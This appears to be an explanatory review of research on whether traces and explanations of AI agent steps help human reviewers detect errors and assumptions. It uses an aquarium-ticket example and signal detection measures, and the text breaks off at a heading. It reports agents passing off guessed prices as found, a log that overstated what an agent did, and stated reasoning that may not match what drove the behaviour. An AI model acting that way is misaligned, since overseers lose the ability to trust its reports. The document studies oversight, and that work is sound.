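# Whether explanations of AI agent steps help human reviewers detect errors and assumptions

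## What a reviewer sees of an agent's work

An AI agent pursues a task through a series of actions, such as browsing websites, running code or editing files. While a chatbot answers in a single reply, an agent given the same request may open dozens of pages, fill in forms and write a short program before it reports anything. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT Work* advises customers to use the chat mode for questions and brainstorming, and the agent for tasks that have several steps and end in a result they can review.

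The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept, correct or stop the agent's work. In everyday use, this is the user who made the request. Reviewers rarely watch everything the agent does. They rely on a trace, which is a record of the agent's plan, actions, stated reasons and evidence, or on something shorter, such as a summary, a justification or a list of assumptions. The word "explanation" covers all of these. Designers provide explanations partly so that people can catch mistakes. Researchers disagree about how often people catch them, and some suspect that an orderly explanation mainly makes the result look sound.

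In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used an agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. It also tended to assume that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can get a separate price by ticking a box. A reviewer needs to check the estimated price, which is an error, differently from the guess about residency, which is an assumption.

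### How a run unfolds

The agent in that study was Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft Research described in *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). A run begins when the user types a request. If the request is unclear, a lead component called the Orchestrator asks a question. The Orchestrator then drafts a plan, a list of steps in plain language. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the sub-agent that will carry it out. One sub-agent browses the web, another writes and runs code, and another handles files. For the aquarium, a plan might be to look up the daily ticket prices, look up the price of the passes and compute the difference. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and execution starts only when the user accepts the plan.

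The system then works in a loop. The Orchestrator checks whether the current step is complete, sends an instruction to a sub-agent, receives the response and moves on. If the plan stops working, it drafts a new one and asks the user to approve it. After the last step, it writes a final answer.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run of this kind as a trajectory:

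τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t is the action it takes and o_t is what it observes in return. Opening the aquarium's ticket page is an action, and the contents of the page are the observation. Once a guessed youth price has entered the state, the agent uses it in later arithmetic just as it would use a price from the website, so the error can carry through to later steps. For this reason, Chaduvula and colleagues define success and failure over the whole trajectory.

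### What appears on the screen

Magentic-UI shows an agent's work in two panels. One holds a text trace with the request, the steps of the plan, and a description of each action under its step. When the user collapses a step, a summary replaces the descriptions of its actions. The other panel shows the browser live while the agent is using it. The system also stores screenshots at regular intervals, and an icon beside an action opens the matching one. The final answer appears at the end, and the user can ask follow-up questions in a chat box.

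Commercial products show users overlapping selections of an agent's work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours by breaking it into smaller steps, while the user follows its progress and approves important actions. It has since replaced an older product whose outputs included source links or screenshots, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes how the user and the agent can look at the same web page. Anthropic's counterpart, Claude Cowork, starts by analysing the request and making a plan, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork*. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* adds that it then displays the files it opens, the tools it uses and the choices it makes. These are the vendors' own descriptions. The displayed choices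 may be incomplete, since an agent may settle something that matters without anything in the run looking like a choice.

### What the final answer leaves out

Suppose the family reads only the last line, which gives one figure for the saving. Write a for an adult's daily ticket, y for a youth ticket and P for the total cost of the passes, and suppose that the two-year-old gets in free. The saving S over four visits is then

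S = 4(2a + y) − P

Take some invented prices: $40 for an adult, $300 for the passes and a guessed youth price of $30. The agent reports a saving of $140. If the real youth price is $20, the saving is $100, because every dollar of error in y moves the answer by four. Now let the family live in Washington, and let residents pay $10 less for each ticket while the passes cost the same. The saving becomes minus $20, and the family should not buy the passes at all. Nothing in "$140" distinguishes it from the other two results. It is a believable amount in the right currency, and the inputs have disappeared into it. (With the full trace open to them, three of the six participants whose agent had guessed the youth price noticed.)

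An error is a step or result that is wrong under the task as the user stated it. For example, the user asked for a comparison of actual prices. The aquarium has a youth price, but the agent used a different number or at best got the right one by luck. An assumption is a choice the agent made that the user did not specify and that can change the result. Residency is one example and the date is another. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the agent could not have learned by searching which to use. The three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, one with the average price, one with the highest and one with weekend prices only.

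A rough test is to ask who has the missing information. The reviewer can get the youth price from the aquarium, but only the family knows where it lives and when it likes to go out. The test is imperfect, since an agent that guesses a price is also making a choice nobody asked for, but reviewers can use it to decide where to look.

Uncertainty means not knowing whether a statement is right, and a true statement can be as uncertain as a false one. The agent that failed to find the youth price had good reason to be uncertain and should have marked its figure as an estimate. *ChatGPT Work for business operations teams* (Stegall, 2026), a training guide from OpenAI, recommends prompts that tell the agent to separate confirmed facts from assumptions and to write "Owner needed" where the sources don't name one. A note saying "Youth price needed" would likewise have been more useful to the family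 than a total. When an agent states its confidence, calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often its statements are right. If a well-calibrated agent gives a hundred prices with 90 percent confidence in each, about ninety should be correct.

### How an assumption survives a perfect check

Reviewers can catch the guessed price if they open the step and look for the youth price in the screenshots, because it isn't there. The assumption about residency is harder to catch, and *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an example of another aquarium visit. A teacher asks an agent what tickets would cost for fifty children aged seven to nine and six adults. She reviews the agent's actions, confirms that the price matches the website and fits her budget, and has the agent buy the tickets. On arrival she owes a surcharge because the agent had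 assumed that all the children were state residents.

The price was task-valid, meaning that it fitted the request as written, but it was not user-valid, because it did not fit the user's actual situation and wishes. The teacher's check was sound but limited. She compared the agent's work with the website, and the two agreed.

The same thing can happen to the family with the annual passes. A reviewer could compare every action and observation in the trajectory with the aquarium's site, redo the arithmetic and, once the youth price is right, find no mismatch. The family's address isn't in any state, action or observation, because the request never mentioned it. A log wouldn't list the unticked box either, because leaving a box unticked is not an action. A screenshot may include the box, but the reviewer still has to see it, realise that it changes the price and connect it with where the family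 lives. So the reviewer needs some idea of the alternatives the agent did not take.

Such assumptions are harder to anticipate when they depend on a website's layout rather than on the user, as seems to have happened in two cases with Magentic-UI. It consistently treated users as non-residents at the Seattle Aquarium, where visitors must tick a box to claim residency, and as residents at the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. Better agents would not remove the problem. *Agentic Path Maps* points out that an agent that always returned a task-valid answer could still return the wrong one for this family.

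Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or giving it more weight than it deserves. The family overrelies if it buys the passes because of the $140 figure. Researchers often measure overreliance with the error detection rate, the share of wrong results that reviewers reject. They also need the false rejection rate, the share of correct results that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless.

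Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the agent did and why. If the agent estimated the youth price, a summary stating that it found all prices on the official site would be unfaithful. "Estimated the youth price" would be faithful, though the total would still be wrong. In another Magentic-UI test task, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed three items as added to the cart when the browser had added only two, and the participant believed the log. Stated reasons deserve particular caution because they are the system's own report and, as Chaduvula and colleagues warn, can differ from what drove its behaviour. They suggest linking each stated intention to the action and tool output that followed, so that discrepancies are visible.

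### Before, during and after the run

A user can review an agent's work when approving its plan, while it is running, or once it has finished.

Approving the plan takes little effort. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a misunderstanding is far easier to fix at this stage than after the agent has run for minutes or hours, and that users can add what they know, for instance that only the manufacturer's site sells a certain charger. However, an early review happens before the relevant facts have turned up. A plan to look up ticket prices seems fine, but the user and the agent may not yet know that the youth price will be hard to find or that the site has a box for residents.

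During the run, the user can watch, pause the agent or take over the browser, and the agent can interrupt the user. Of the two participants who noticed the residency assumption, one did so because Magentic-UI asked and the other happened to be watching at the right time. Magentic-UI is designed to interrupt the user as little as possible, and its Orchestrator has instructions to do its best with the other agents before asking for help. A separate action guard stops the run for approval when an action is irreversible or potentially harmful. It always requires approval for file uploads and never for scrolling, while a language model determines whether approval is needed for cases in between, such as clicking a button.

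Commercial agents have similar gates. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent requests confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three settings for the company's browser agent: the user approves each action, the system approves those it judges safe, or nothing checks them. The side panel starts in the second setting, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. These gates are meant to prevent harmful actions. Estimating a ticket price does no immediate harm and commits the family to nothing, so it would probably pass all but the strictest gates.

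The remaining check comes after the agent finishes, when the reviewer has the answer and the trace and must decide how much to read. OpenAI tells users to check the result and its sources before relying on it, and Stegall asks that a person trace at least one material claim back to the records. Selective intervention means checking or correcting only some steps or results, chosen by risk or uncertainty.

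Most people seem to want to review at this late stage. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the twelve participants said they would like to leave the agent running, do something else and come back, in large part because Magentic-UI was slow. Nine expected to use such a system mainly to gather information to look over later. Products now encourage this habit. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, keeps working after the user has closed the computer, and pauses when it needs input, a sign-in or a confirmation. This also makes economic sense, because an agent that needs constant watching saves its user little time, while several agents working in parallel can each get part of a job done, even if none is as good as a person. Mozannar and colleagues see people's capacity to oversee all these agents as the main limit.

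A user who returns without having followed the work may have to check a record of many steps. If checking it takes longer than doing the task by hand, the agent has saved no time. One participant said that after missing the moment, "it's hard for me to go back."

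## Four views of what explanations do for a reviewer

People who build and study agents disagree about what a reviewer gains from an explanation. Some hold that nobody can oversee an agent whose steps are hidden. Others think explanations persuade more than they inform. A third group thinks they help only when they disclose what the agent assumed, failed to find and passed over. A fourth would rely less on reading, and would either have agents ask before acting or fit the work to what overseers can sustain. Much of the writing on all sides consists of position papers, which draw on earlier research and do not test their own proposals.

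### Nobody can correct an action they cannot see

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI made an early case for visible steps in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), which called for "legibility" of agent activity. They argue that an agent has to get many actions right in a row, so failures that are rare at any one step become likely over the whole run. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance of fifty correct steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. Testers cannot foresee every situation an agent will meet, so some failures will reach users. Users who know what the agent did and why can more easily notice that something has gone wrong and intervene.

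OpenAI's paper recommends showing users a ledger of the agent's actions and the reasoning behind them. Reading a ledger takes less effort than approving each action, so it can cover many more actions without slowing the agent down. The reasoning gives the actions context and can reveal that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Language models write out much of this reasoning in plain language as a chain of thought, which the paper calls a "convenient source of truth" about how an agent chose its action. But it warns that models sometimes do not rely on their chains of thought, so showing them may give users a false sense of security. *Visibility into AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, extends the argument to governments and civil society, which could use activity logs and real-time monitoring to prepare for more advanced agents.

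Designers of human-in-the-loop interfaces reason similarly. Systems such as Magentic-UI, Cocoa and CowPilot give users controls for correcting an agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that users must find and define a problem before these controls are useful. If the agent has selected museum tickets for the wrong day, a takeover button will not help a user who hasn't noticed the date. Studies of these systems have found that people and agents together do better than agents alone. This supports human involvement, but it does not show that reading a trace helped.

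Checking only an agent's answer can miss a flawed method. Passi and Singh (*The Oversight Fallacy*, 2026) observed a computational biology team testing agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare fruit flies' speed with a light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted margin. A less typical fly would have given a wrong answer. The team discovered the shortcut only by going back over the agent's steps.

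In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) want developers to make an agent's whole run traceable, from forming a goal to evaluating the outcome. They argue that existing tools for explaining AI models are not enough. One of these, SHAP, gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction by comparing results across combinations of inputs. Applying it to an agent's perception, planning, reasoning and tool use would require comparing 2⁴, or 16, combinations of these components. Most would be meaningless, because an agent without perception has nothing to plan with. Errors also take time to surface. In one of their examples, a mistake in perception constrains the agent's reasoning two steps later and its choice of tool four steps later, but the run doesn't fail until seven steps after the mistake. A reviewer who looks only at the failing step may not find the cause.

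Visible steps are also supposed to help people trust an agent when it deserves trust. *ReTrace* (2025) describes a tool that turns a model's reasoning into interactive diagrams. Many users based their confidence on understanding how the model reached its result, though some became more doubtful after seeing signs of uncertainty and rechecking in its reasoning. The questions were easy, and people judged most answers correctly whichever display they used, so the study provides little evidence about whether understanding the reasoning makes people confident in the right cases.

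### A fluent account is evidence of fluency

Sceptics doubt that a convincing explanation shows why a decision was made. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) separates faithful explanations from those that are merely plausible to a reader. Large language models are very good at writing plausible reasons. According to the paper, they deserve credit for generating a rationale but not for explaining a decision, because the rationale may not identify what produced the decision. People have the same weakness, and in psychology experiments they have given convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

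Odds make the point more exact. Let C mean that the agent's result is correct, W that it is wrong, and E that it comes with a convincing explanation. A reviewer who sees the explanation should then reason as follows:

P(C | E) / P(W | E) = [P(C) / P(W)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | W)]

Suppose that three in four results are correct, so the odds start at 3 to 1. If the agent writes a convincing explanation for 95 percent of its correct results and 95 percent of its wrong ones, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. If it does so for only 80 percent of its wrong results, the reviewer's confidence should rise from 75 to 78 percent. These figures are invented, but the aquarium example shows why the fraction may be close to 1. A summary saying that the agent looked up the prices, compared them and computed the saving is just as convincing when one of the prices is a guess.

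Reviewers may give explanations far more weight than this. When people cannot easily verify a claim, they tend to judge an explanation by its coherence, fluency and source, according to a summary of persuasion research in *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. It also cites research in which even experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

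An agent's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, may be especially persuasive because it often imitates the style of human reasoning. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) warns that this can create false trust and cites an experiment in which showing people such text made them more likely to accept wrong answers. Asking the agent to justify itself afterwards does not solve this problem. OpenAI's paper predicts that the agent would confabulate its reasoning, and Passi and Singh consider an agent's own narration a poor, if not harmful, substitute for records that a reviewer can audit.

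This argument is strongest against summaries and justifications. It is weaker against a screenshot of the aquarium's website, which the agent did not write, or a log entry that reads "estimated youth price". The log entry may also be fluent, but it points the reviewer to a specific item to check.

### Explanations that disclose assumptions and gaps

In terms of the odds, an explanation is useful if it includes details that are more likely to appear when the result is wrong than when it is right, such as "Youth price not found." Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accordingly argue that a trace should also cover what the agent did not do. Users cannot specify a task completely in advance, and asking them about every choice would burden them too much. But a small choice can change the answer, so the display should show the choices that did not warrant interrupting the user.

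Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest listing the agent's assumptions, since naming one brings its alternatives to mind. A family from Seattle that reads "assumed you live outside Washington State" knows at once that the assumption is wrong. They also suggest separating requirements that the evidence contradicts from requirements for which the agent found no evidence. If the aquarium's website lists a different youth price, the reviewer can correct the figure, but if the agent never found a youth price, someone has to keep looking. Their other suggestions are to summarise dead ends and to try several paths to get a range of results. With the invented prices used earlier for the annual passes, the range would run from a loss of $20 to a saving of $140, so the family would know not to buy yet.

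Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, arrive at a similar position from research on communication. They are concerned with what users regard as the source of an action. Users who see the agent as merely carrying out their own goals are less likely to scrutinise its decisions. Users who know that several sub-agents took part may go wrong differently, by treating agreement among the sub-agents as confirmation or by assuming that a specialised sub-agent must be right. Jang and Sundar propose three types of explanation:

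- Action-process explanations set out what the system did, in what order and why, and which sub-agent did it. Each step would carry a label for its role. "Curator", for gathering information, would prompt the user to check the sources, while "Co-Author", for help with writing, would prompt a check that the draft matches what the user meant.
- Uncertainty explanations cover what the system does not know, what it assumed, which sources it relied on and where its result is most likely to be unreliable.
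- Coordination explanations describe how the sub-agents divided the work, whether they were really independent and how the system resolved disagreements.

For the family at the aquarium, an action-process explanation would list the searches and the arithmetic, and an uncertainty explanation would flag the youth price and the residency as uncertain. A coordination explanation might show that the sub-agent doing the arithmetic had accepted a figure from the web-browsing sub-agent without checking it.

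Jang and Sundar would show the planned steps and the division of roles before the run, while the user can still correct a misunderstanding. Uncertainty is harder to state in advance, because the agent may be unable to predict what it will fail to find. They would show it during the run, when the user should be able to step in, or afterwards, when it can help the reviewer find the weakest part.

Jang and Sundar also warn that too much explanation can overwhelm users and that badly designed explanations can cause over-trust. They thought ChatGPT's agent mode at the time showed too many steps for users to review. They propose letting users choose which explanations they see and when, but the evidence for this is thin. In one study they cite, people who could customise the tone and length of a chatbot's answers felt more in control, but that does not mean they would catch more of an agent's errors.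 A family that has never thought about residency also has little reason to switch on the explanation that would mention it.

### Reading as the wrong place for the burden

Mitchell and colleagues object to making oversight depend so heavily on the user. The person who wants the task done must also approve actions, check steps and foresee consequences. The user can also have a great deal to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to produce an answer of two city names. Reading those messages would take about half an hour at an ordinary reading speed.

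Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot keep reviewing carefully, and that "oversight degrades the overseer." Users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. They fall back on quick judgements and find it hard to switch to careful analysis in the middle of a task. Over time, they also get out of practice at the work itself. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, because a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared for when it fails. Better explanations do not solve this, because judging them takes the same attention and knowledge that users are losing.

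Mitchell and colleagues think the harm could spread to the agents. Developers commonly use people's feedback to train models and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers quickly approve confident summaries, training may favour them, and later reviewers will have even less reason to look closely. They present this loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it.

They would therefore design agents around what people can sustain. An agent could work within set limits and stop for explicit verification before a consequential step, perhaps offering several options. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the task without AI. They could also plant errors to check whether reviewers still catch them. Planted errors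 and breaks work even when the reviewer's judgement has already declined.

Passi and Singh would put more of the effort before the run, in what they call steering. Users restrict what the agent may access or spend, revise its plan and supply missing context. Builders and employers would share responsibility for making this possible, because otherwise users are blamed for failures they had no practical way to prevent. Passi and Singh acknowledge that steering also burdens users, who have to anticipate what might go wrong. An agent that asks the family where they live takes over some of that work, and they don't have to search for an unticked box. OpenAI's paper also favours such questions but notes that asking too often makes a system harder to use and can raise privacy problems.

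The evidence for this position is uneven. Research on automation goes back decades, but much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite on lost skills concerns other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or consists of self-reports. They concede that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Many of their remedies, such as having reviewers work in shifts, also assume an employer and so don't suit a family buying aquarium passes.

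### Where the views are compatible

These positions overlap considerably. OpenAI called for legibility but also warned about unfaithful reasoning and chains of thought too long for a user to follow. Zhu and colleagues also caution that fluent rationales may not reflect the computations behind an output. Someone who distrusts an agent's stated reasons can still want a ledger of its actions. Mitchell and colleagues consider better tools and transparency necessary but insufficient. A checkpoint that offers several options would serve the same purpose during the run as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues want the trace to serve afterwards. The works by Mitchell and colleagues and by Passi and Singh are not fully independent, since Samir Passi co-wrote both.

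Passi and Singh call for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", which most of the others could probably accept. In the fly laboratory, a researcher checked an analysis of leg movements with a simple plot. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the plot did not, he could see at a glance, without reading a log, that something had already gone wrong. But even a good cue like this can miss errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The lines would still alternate, so the plot would look right.

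### Six questions on which they part

The remaining disagreements come down to six questions:

1. How should designers judge an explanation? They can ask whether users find it clear or whether users catch more errors with it. Zhu and colleagues would judge explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, and a very clear explanation could still do badly on that test.
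2. Does plausibility displace checking? If it does, reviewers will accept more wrong answers when they see an explanation than when they see the answer alone. Supporters of visible steps would expect the reverse.
3. Do visible steps raise the error detection rate? People cannot correct what they cannot see, but they can also look straight at an error and miss it. The result may depend on whether they work with the evidence themselves or only read about it.
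4. Do disclosed choices change reviewers' judgement? A list of assumptions may prompt a reviewer to think of alternatives. It may also look like one more sign that the agent was careful.
5. Do agents report themselves accurately? A note that the youth price is missing helps only if it reliably appears when the price is missing, and an agent may not register an assumption as an assumption at all.
6. Can reviewers safely check only part of the work? If nobody can keep reading everything, someone has to choose which steps deserve attention, or the agent has to choose when to ask. An error in a step that nobody selects will go through.

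## Judging an explanation by its clarity or by what reviewers catch

Suppose a designer could report the aquarium task in either a tidy paragraph that ends with the saving or a plainer list that includes the line "estimated youth price". The designer could ask people which one they find clearer, more satisfying or easier to trust, or could show them a mixture of right and wrong results and count how many wrong ones they reject. People could easily rate the tidy paragraph higher but reject fewer wrong results when they read it.

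### The case for asking readers

Ratings are easy to collect. *TraceView* (2026) describes a viewer for the traces of agents that repair software, which five computer science researchers tried before filling in a survey about its clarity and usefulness. The survey was meant to gather design feedback, and five people are enough to find problems such as a confusing button. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly had participants rank trace designs by preference.

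Measuring error detection takes more work than measuring clarity. Researchers have to know which results are wrong, so they need tasks with known answers or errors they planted themselves. They also need many reviews. If an agent is right 80 percent of the time, a reviewer who checks ten results will see about two errors, and twenty reviewers will see about forty in total. With only forty chances to catch an error, a measured detection rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

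A better argument for ratings than cost is that an unreadable explanation helps no one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, sets three conditions for monitoring an AI system: the overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. A line about the youth price is useless on the ninth screen of a log that nobody finishes. If readers complain that they got lost, the designer learns that they may have missed or misinterpreted information.

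Readers are much worse at judging whether they have the right information, because they would have to know what is missing. The teacher who bought tickets for fifty children would probably have rated the agent's explanation highly until she reached the ticket desk and learned what it had left out.

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) want developers to consider what people do with an explanation as well as whether it is readable. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers and catalogued 60 actions that these users would take based on 12 kinds of information. Some of these actions are changes in the user's thinking. One doctor, asked what they would do after learning which variables a model had used, answered, "I would trust the application more." Whether that added trust is good or bad depends on whether the model's recommendation is right, so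 developers still have to check the recommendation to know whether the explanation helped.

### Ratings of DeepSeek R1's reasoning

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) asked 100 people to rate texts based on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model that writes at length before it answers. Each question came with a list of dated facts about a person. One question was which position the French politician Gilbert Collard held while he sat in the European Parliament.

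Four groups of 25 people saw the same five questions with answers, and each group saw a different kind of text alongside them:

- R1's own reasoning
- a summary of that reasoning
- an explanation that another model wrote afterwards
- a short, correct trace that the researchers generated by rule, which named the type of time relation and quoted the relevant fact

For the Collard question, R1's reasoning was about 300 words long, including second thoughts about whether party membership counts as a position. The rule-built trace was two sentences long.

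Participants rated six statements from 1 to 5, such as whether they could follow each step without confusion. R1's reasoning scored between 3.31 and 3.48, the summaries between 4.24 and 4.55, the later explanations between 4.26 and 4.29, and the rule-built traces between 4.56 and 4.86. The researchers call these figures medians, but they look like averages. Readers of R1's reasoning also rated the task's mental demand at 4.65, compared with 2.31 for readers of the rule-built traces. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), by the same researchers, gives the same ratings, so the two papers count as one user study.

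The researchers compared these ratings with the accuracy of four other, smaller models, which they trained on each kind of text and then tested on answering questions. R1's reasoning, which people found hardest to read, produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The rule-built traces produced less accurate models than the summaries and explanations did.

The study did not measure error detection. Participants only rated the text and were not asked whether the answers were right. Readers of R1's reasoning might have missed more errors because the text was long and muddled, or caught more because its signs of uncertainty gave them a reason to doubt the model.

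The training experiments do give a reason to test error detection. After training on the rule-built traces, one small model gave a wrong answer after a correct trace in up to 52 percent of cases. A reviewer who accepted an answer because its trace was correct would often have been mistaken. The model was far smaller than those that run today's agents, so the rate is weak evidence about them.

### Feeling informed and being informed

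*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with a test of what people had learned. Its 200 participants looked at jagged line graphs that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A coloured overlay showed which stretch the AI had used, and the researchers shifted it to cover 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the true stretch, depending on the group. After twenty practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's label for twenty more.

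People with the accurate overlay predicted 69 percent of the labels correctly. The other groups predicted 62.5, 54 and 52.5 percent correctly, and guessing would give 50. Of the people with the accurate overlay, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40 percent of those with the 70 percent overlay and 37 percent of those with the least accurate one. Many people evidently felt that they understood the AI when their predictions were little better than guessing.

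The five ratings, which covered qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, also correlated more strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) than with task accuracy (at most 0.24 overall). The correlations with task accuracy were higher when the overlay was accurate (0.28 to 0.43) and mostly close to zero otherwise. A feeling of understanding therefore seems to be somewhat informative when an explanation is accurate, but someone reviewing an agent usually can't tell in advance whether it is.

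Predicting an AI's decisions is a different task from catching its errors, and the simulated AI in this study made no errors. The test was also an imperfect measure of understanding, since only 12 of the 23 people who had the accurate overlay and scored at least 80 percent could name the rule.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that users could act on with placebo explanations and with none. Users scored higher with the explanations they could act on, although the advantage over no explanation was not statistically significant in at least one comparison. Answers to the closing survey did not differ significantly between the groups, so someone relying on the survey alone might have concluded that placebos were just as good. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews earlier research in which users preferred and trusted an interface that made them perform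 worse. It also cites a comparison in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy.

### Four outcomes of a review

To judge an explanation by performance, researchers sort each review into one of four outcomes:

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Result is wrong** | caught error | missed error |
| **Result is right** | false rejection | correct acceptance |

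The main measures follow from the counts:

Error detection rate: D = caught errors / (caught errors + missed errors)

False rejection rate: F = false rejections / (false rejections + correct acceptances)

Accuracy = (caught errors + correct acceptances) / all results

In an invented example, an agent produces 100 results, 20 of them wrong. Three groups of reviewers see the same results, but each group gets a different explanation. With explanation A, reviewers catch 30 percent of the errors and reject 5 percent of the correct results. With B the figures are 60 and 10 percent, and with C they are 50 and 16 percent.

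| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Right results rejected, out of 80 | 4 | 8 | 12.8 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 84% | 77.2% |

B comes out ahead here. But a reviewer who accepted everything would score 80 percent, which beats C, without catching a single error. Accuracy also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If w is the share of wrong results, then

Accuracy = w × D + (1 − w) × (1 − F)

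Suppose the agent improves until only 2 percent of its results are wrong, while reviewers catch errors and reject correct results at the same rates as before. Accuracy is then about 94 percent with A and 89 percent with B. B's reviewers still catch twice as many of the errors, but errors are now so rare that the extra false rejections outweigh them. A gives higher accuracy than B whenever fewer than one in seven results are wrong.

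### Telling right from wrong, or only rejecting more

C's reviewers catch more errors than A's, but they also reject more than three times as many correct results. They may be more suspicious of everything rather than better at recognising errors. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two possibilities.

The theory assumes that each result looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong results look more suspicious on average, but the impressions from right and wrong results form two overlapping bell curves with the same spread. The reviewer rejects any result that looks suspicious enough to pass a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in units of their spread, is called d′ ("d-prime"). A larger d′ means the reviewer can tell right results from wrong ones more easily, wherever the threshold lies.

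Researchers can work out d′ from the two rates. The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Put the centre of the right results at 0 and the centre of the wrong ones at d′, and call the threshold t. The share of right results above the threshold is F, so t = −z(F). The share of wrong results above it is D, so z(D) = d′ − t. Together these give

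d′ = z(D) − z(F)

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same theory to language models that must decide when to act, also gives the standard formula for the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two curves:

c = −½ [z(D) + z(F)]

A high c means that the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before rejecting anything. In the example:

| | z(D) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
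| A | −0.52 | −1.64 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| B | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.00 | −0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

So C's reviewers are slightly worse than A's at telling right results from wrong ones, and they catch more errors only because they reject more readily. If A's reviewers rejected readily enough to turn down 16 percent of the right results, as C's do, they would catch about 55 percent of the errors, compared with 50 percent for C's.

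C could still be the better choice as things stand. It lets four fewer errors through than A but causes about nine more false rejections, so it is better if a missed error is more than 2.2 times as bad as a false rejection. That might be true for tickets the family can't return. But a designer who wants readers to be more suspicious could first try asking A's readers to be stricter, because that might catch as many errors as C with fewer false rejections.

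*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar argument about people who work with AI advice. A system can leave their overall performance unchanged but still shift how much evidence they require, and so change which errors they make. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as a signal detection task.

Some studies count acceptances, while others count rejections. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for instance, compares how often people accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice when they had initially disagreed with the AI. Counting acceptances instead of rejections does not change d′.

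If a reviewer catches all four errors in a small test, D is 100 percent and z(D) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90 percent. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this remedy in a study of whether people can spot AI teammates. The assumption of equal bell curves can also be wrong. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes signal detection measures for explanations in recommender systems and uses a nonparametric alternative called A′.

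### One study that used both standards

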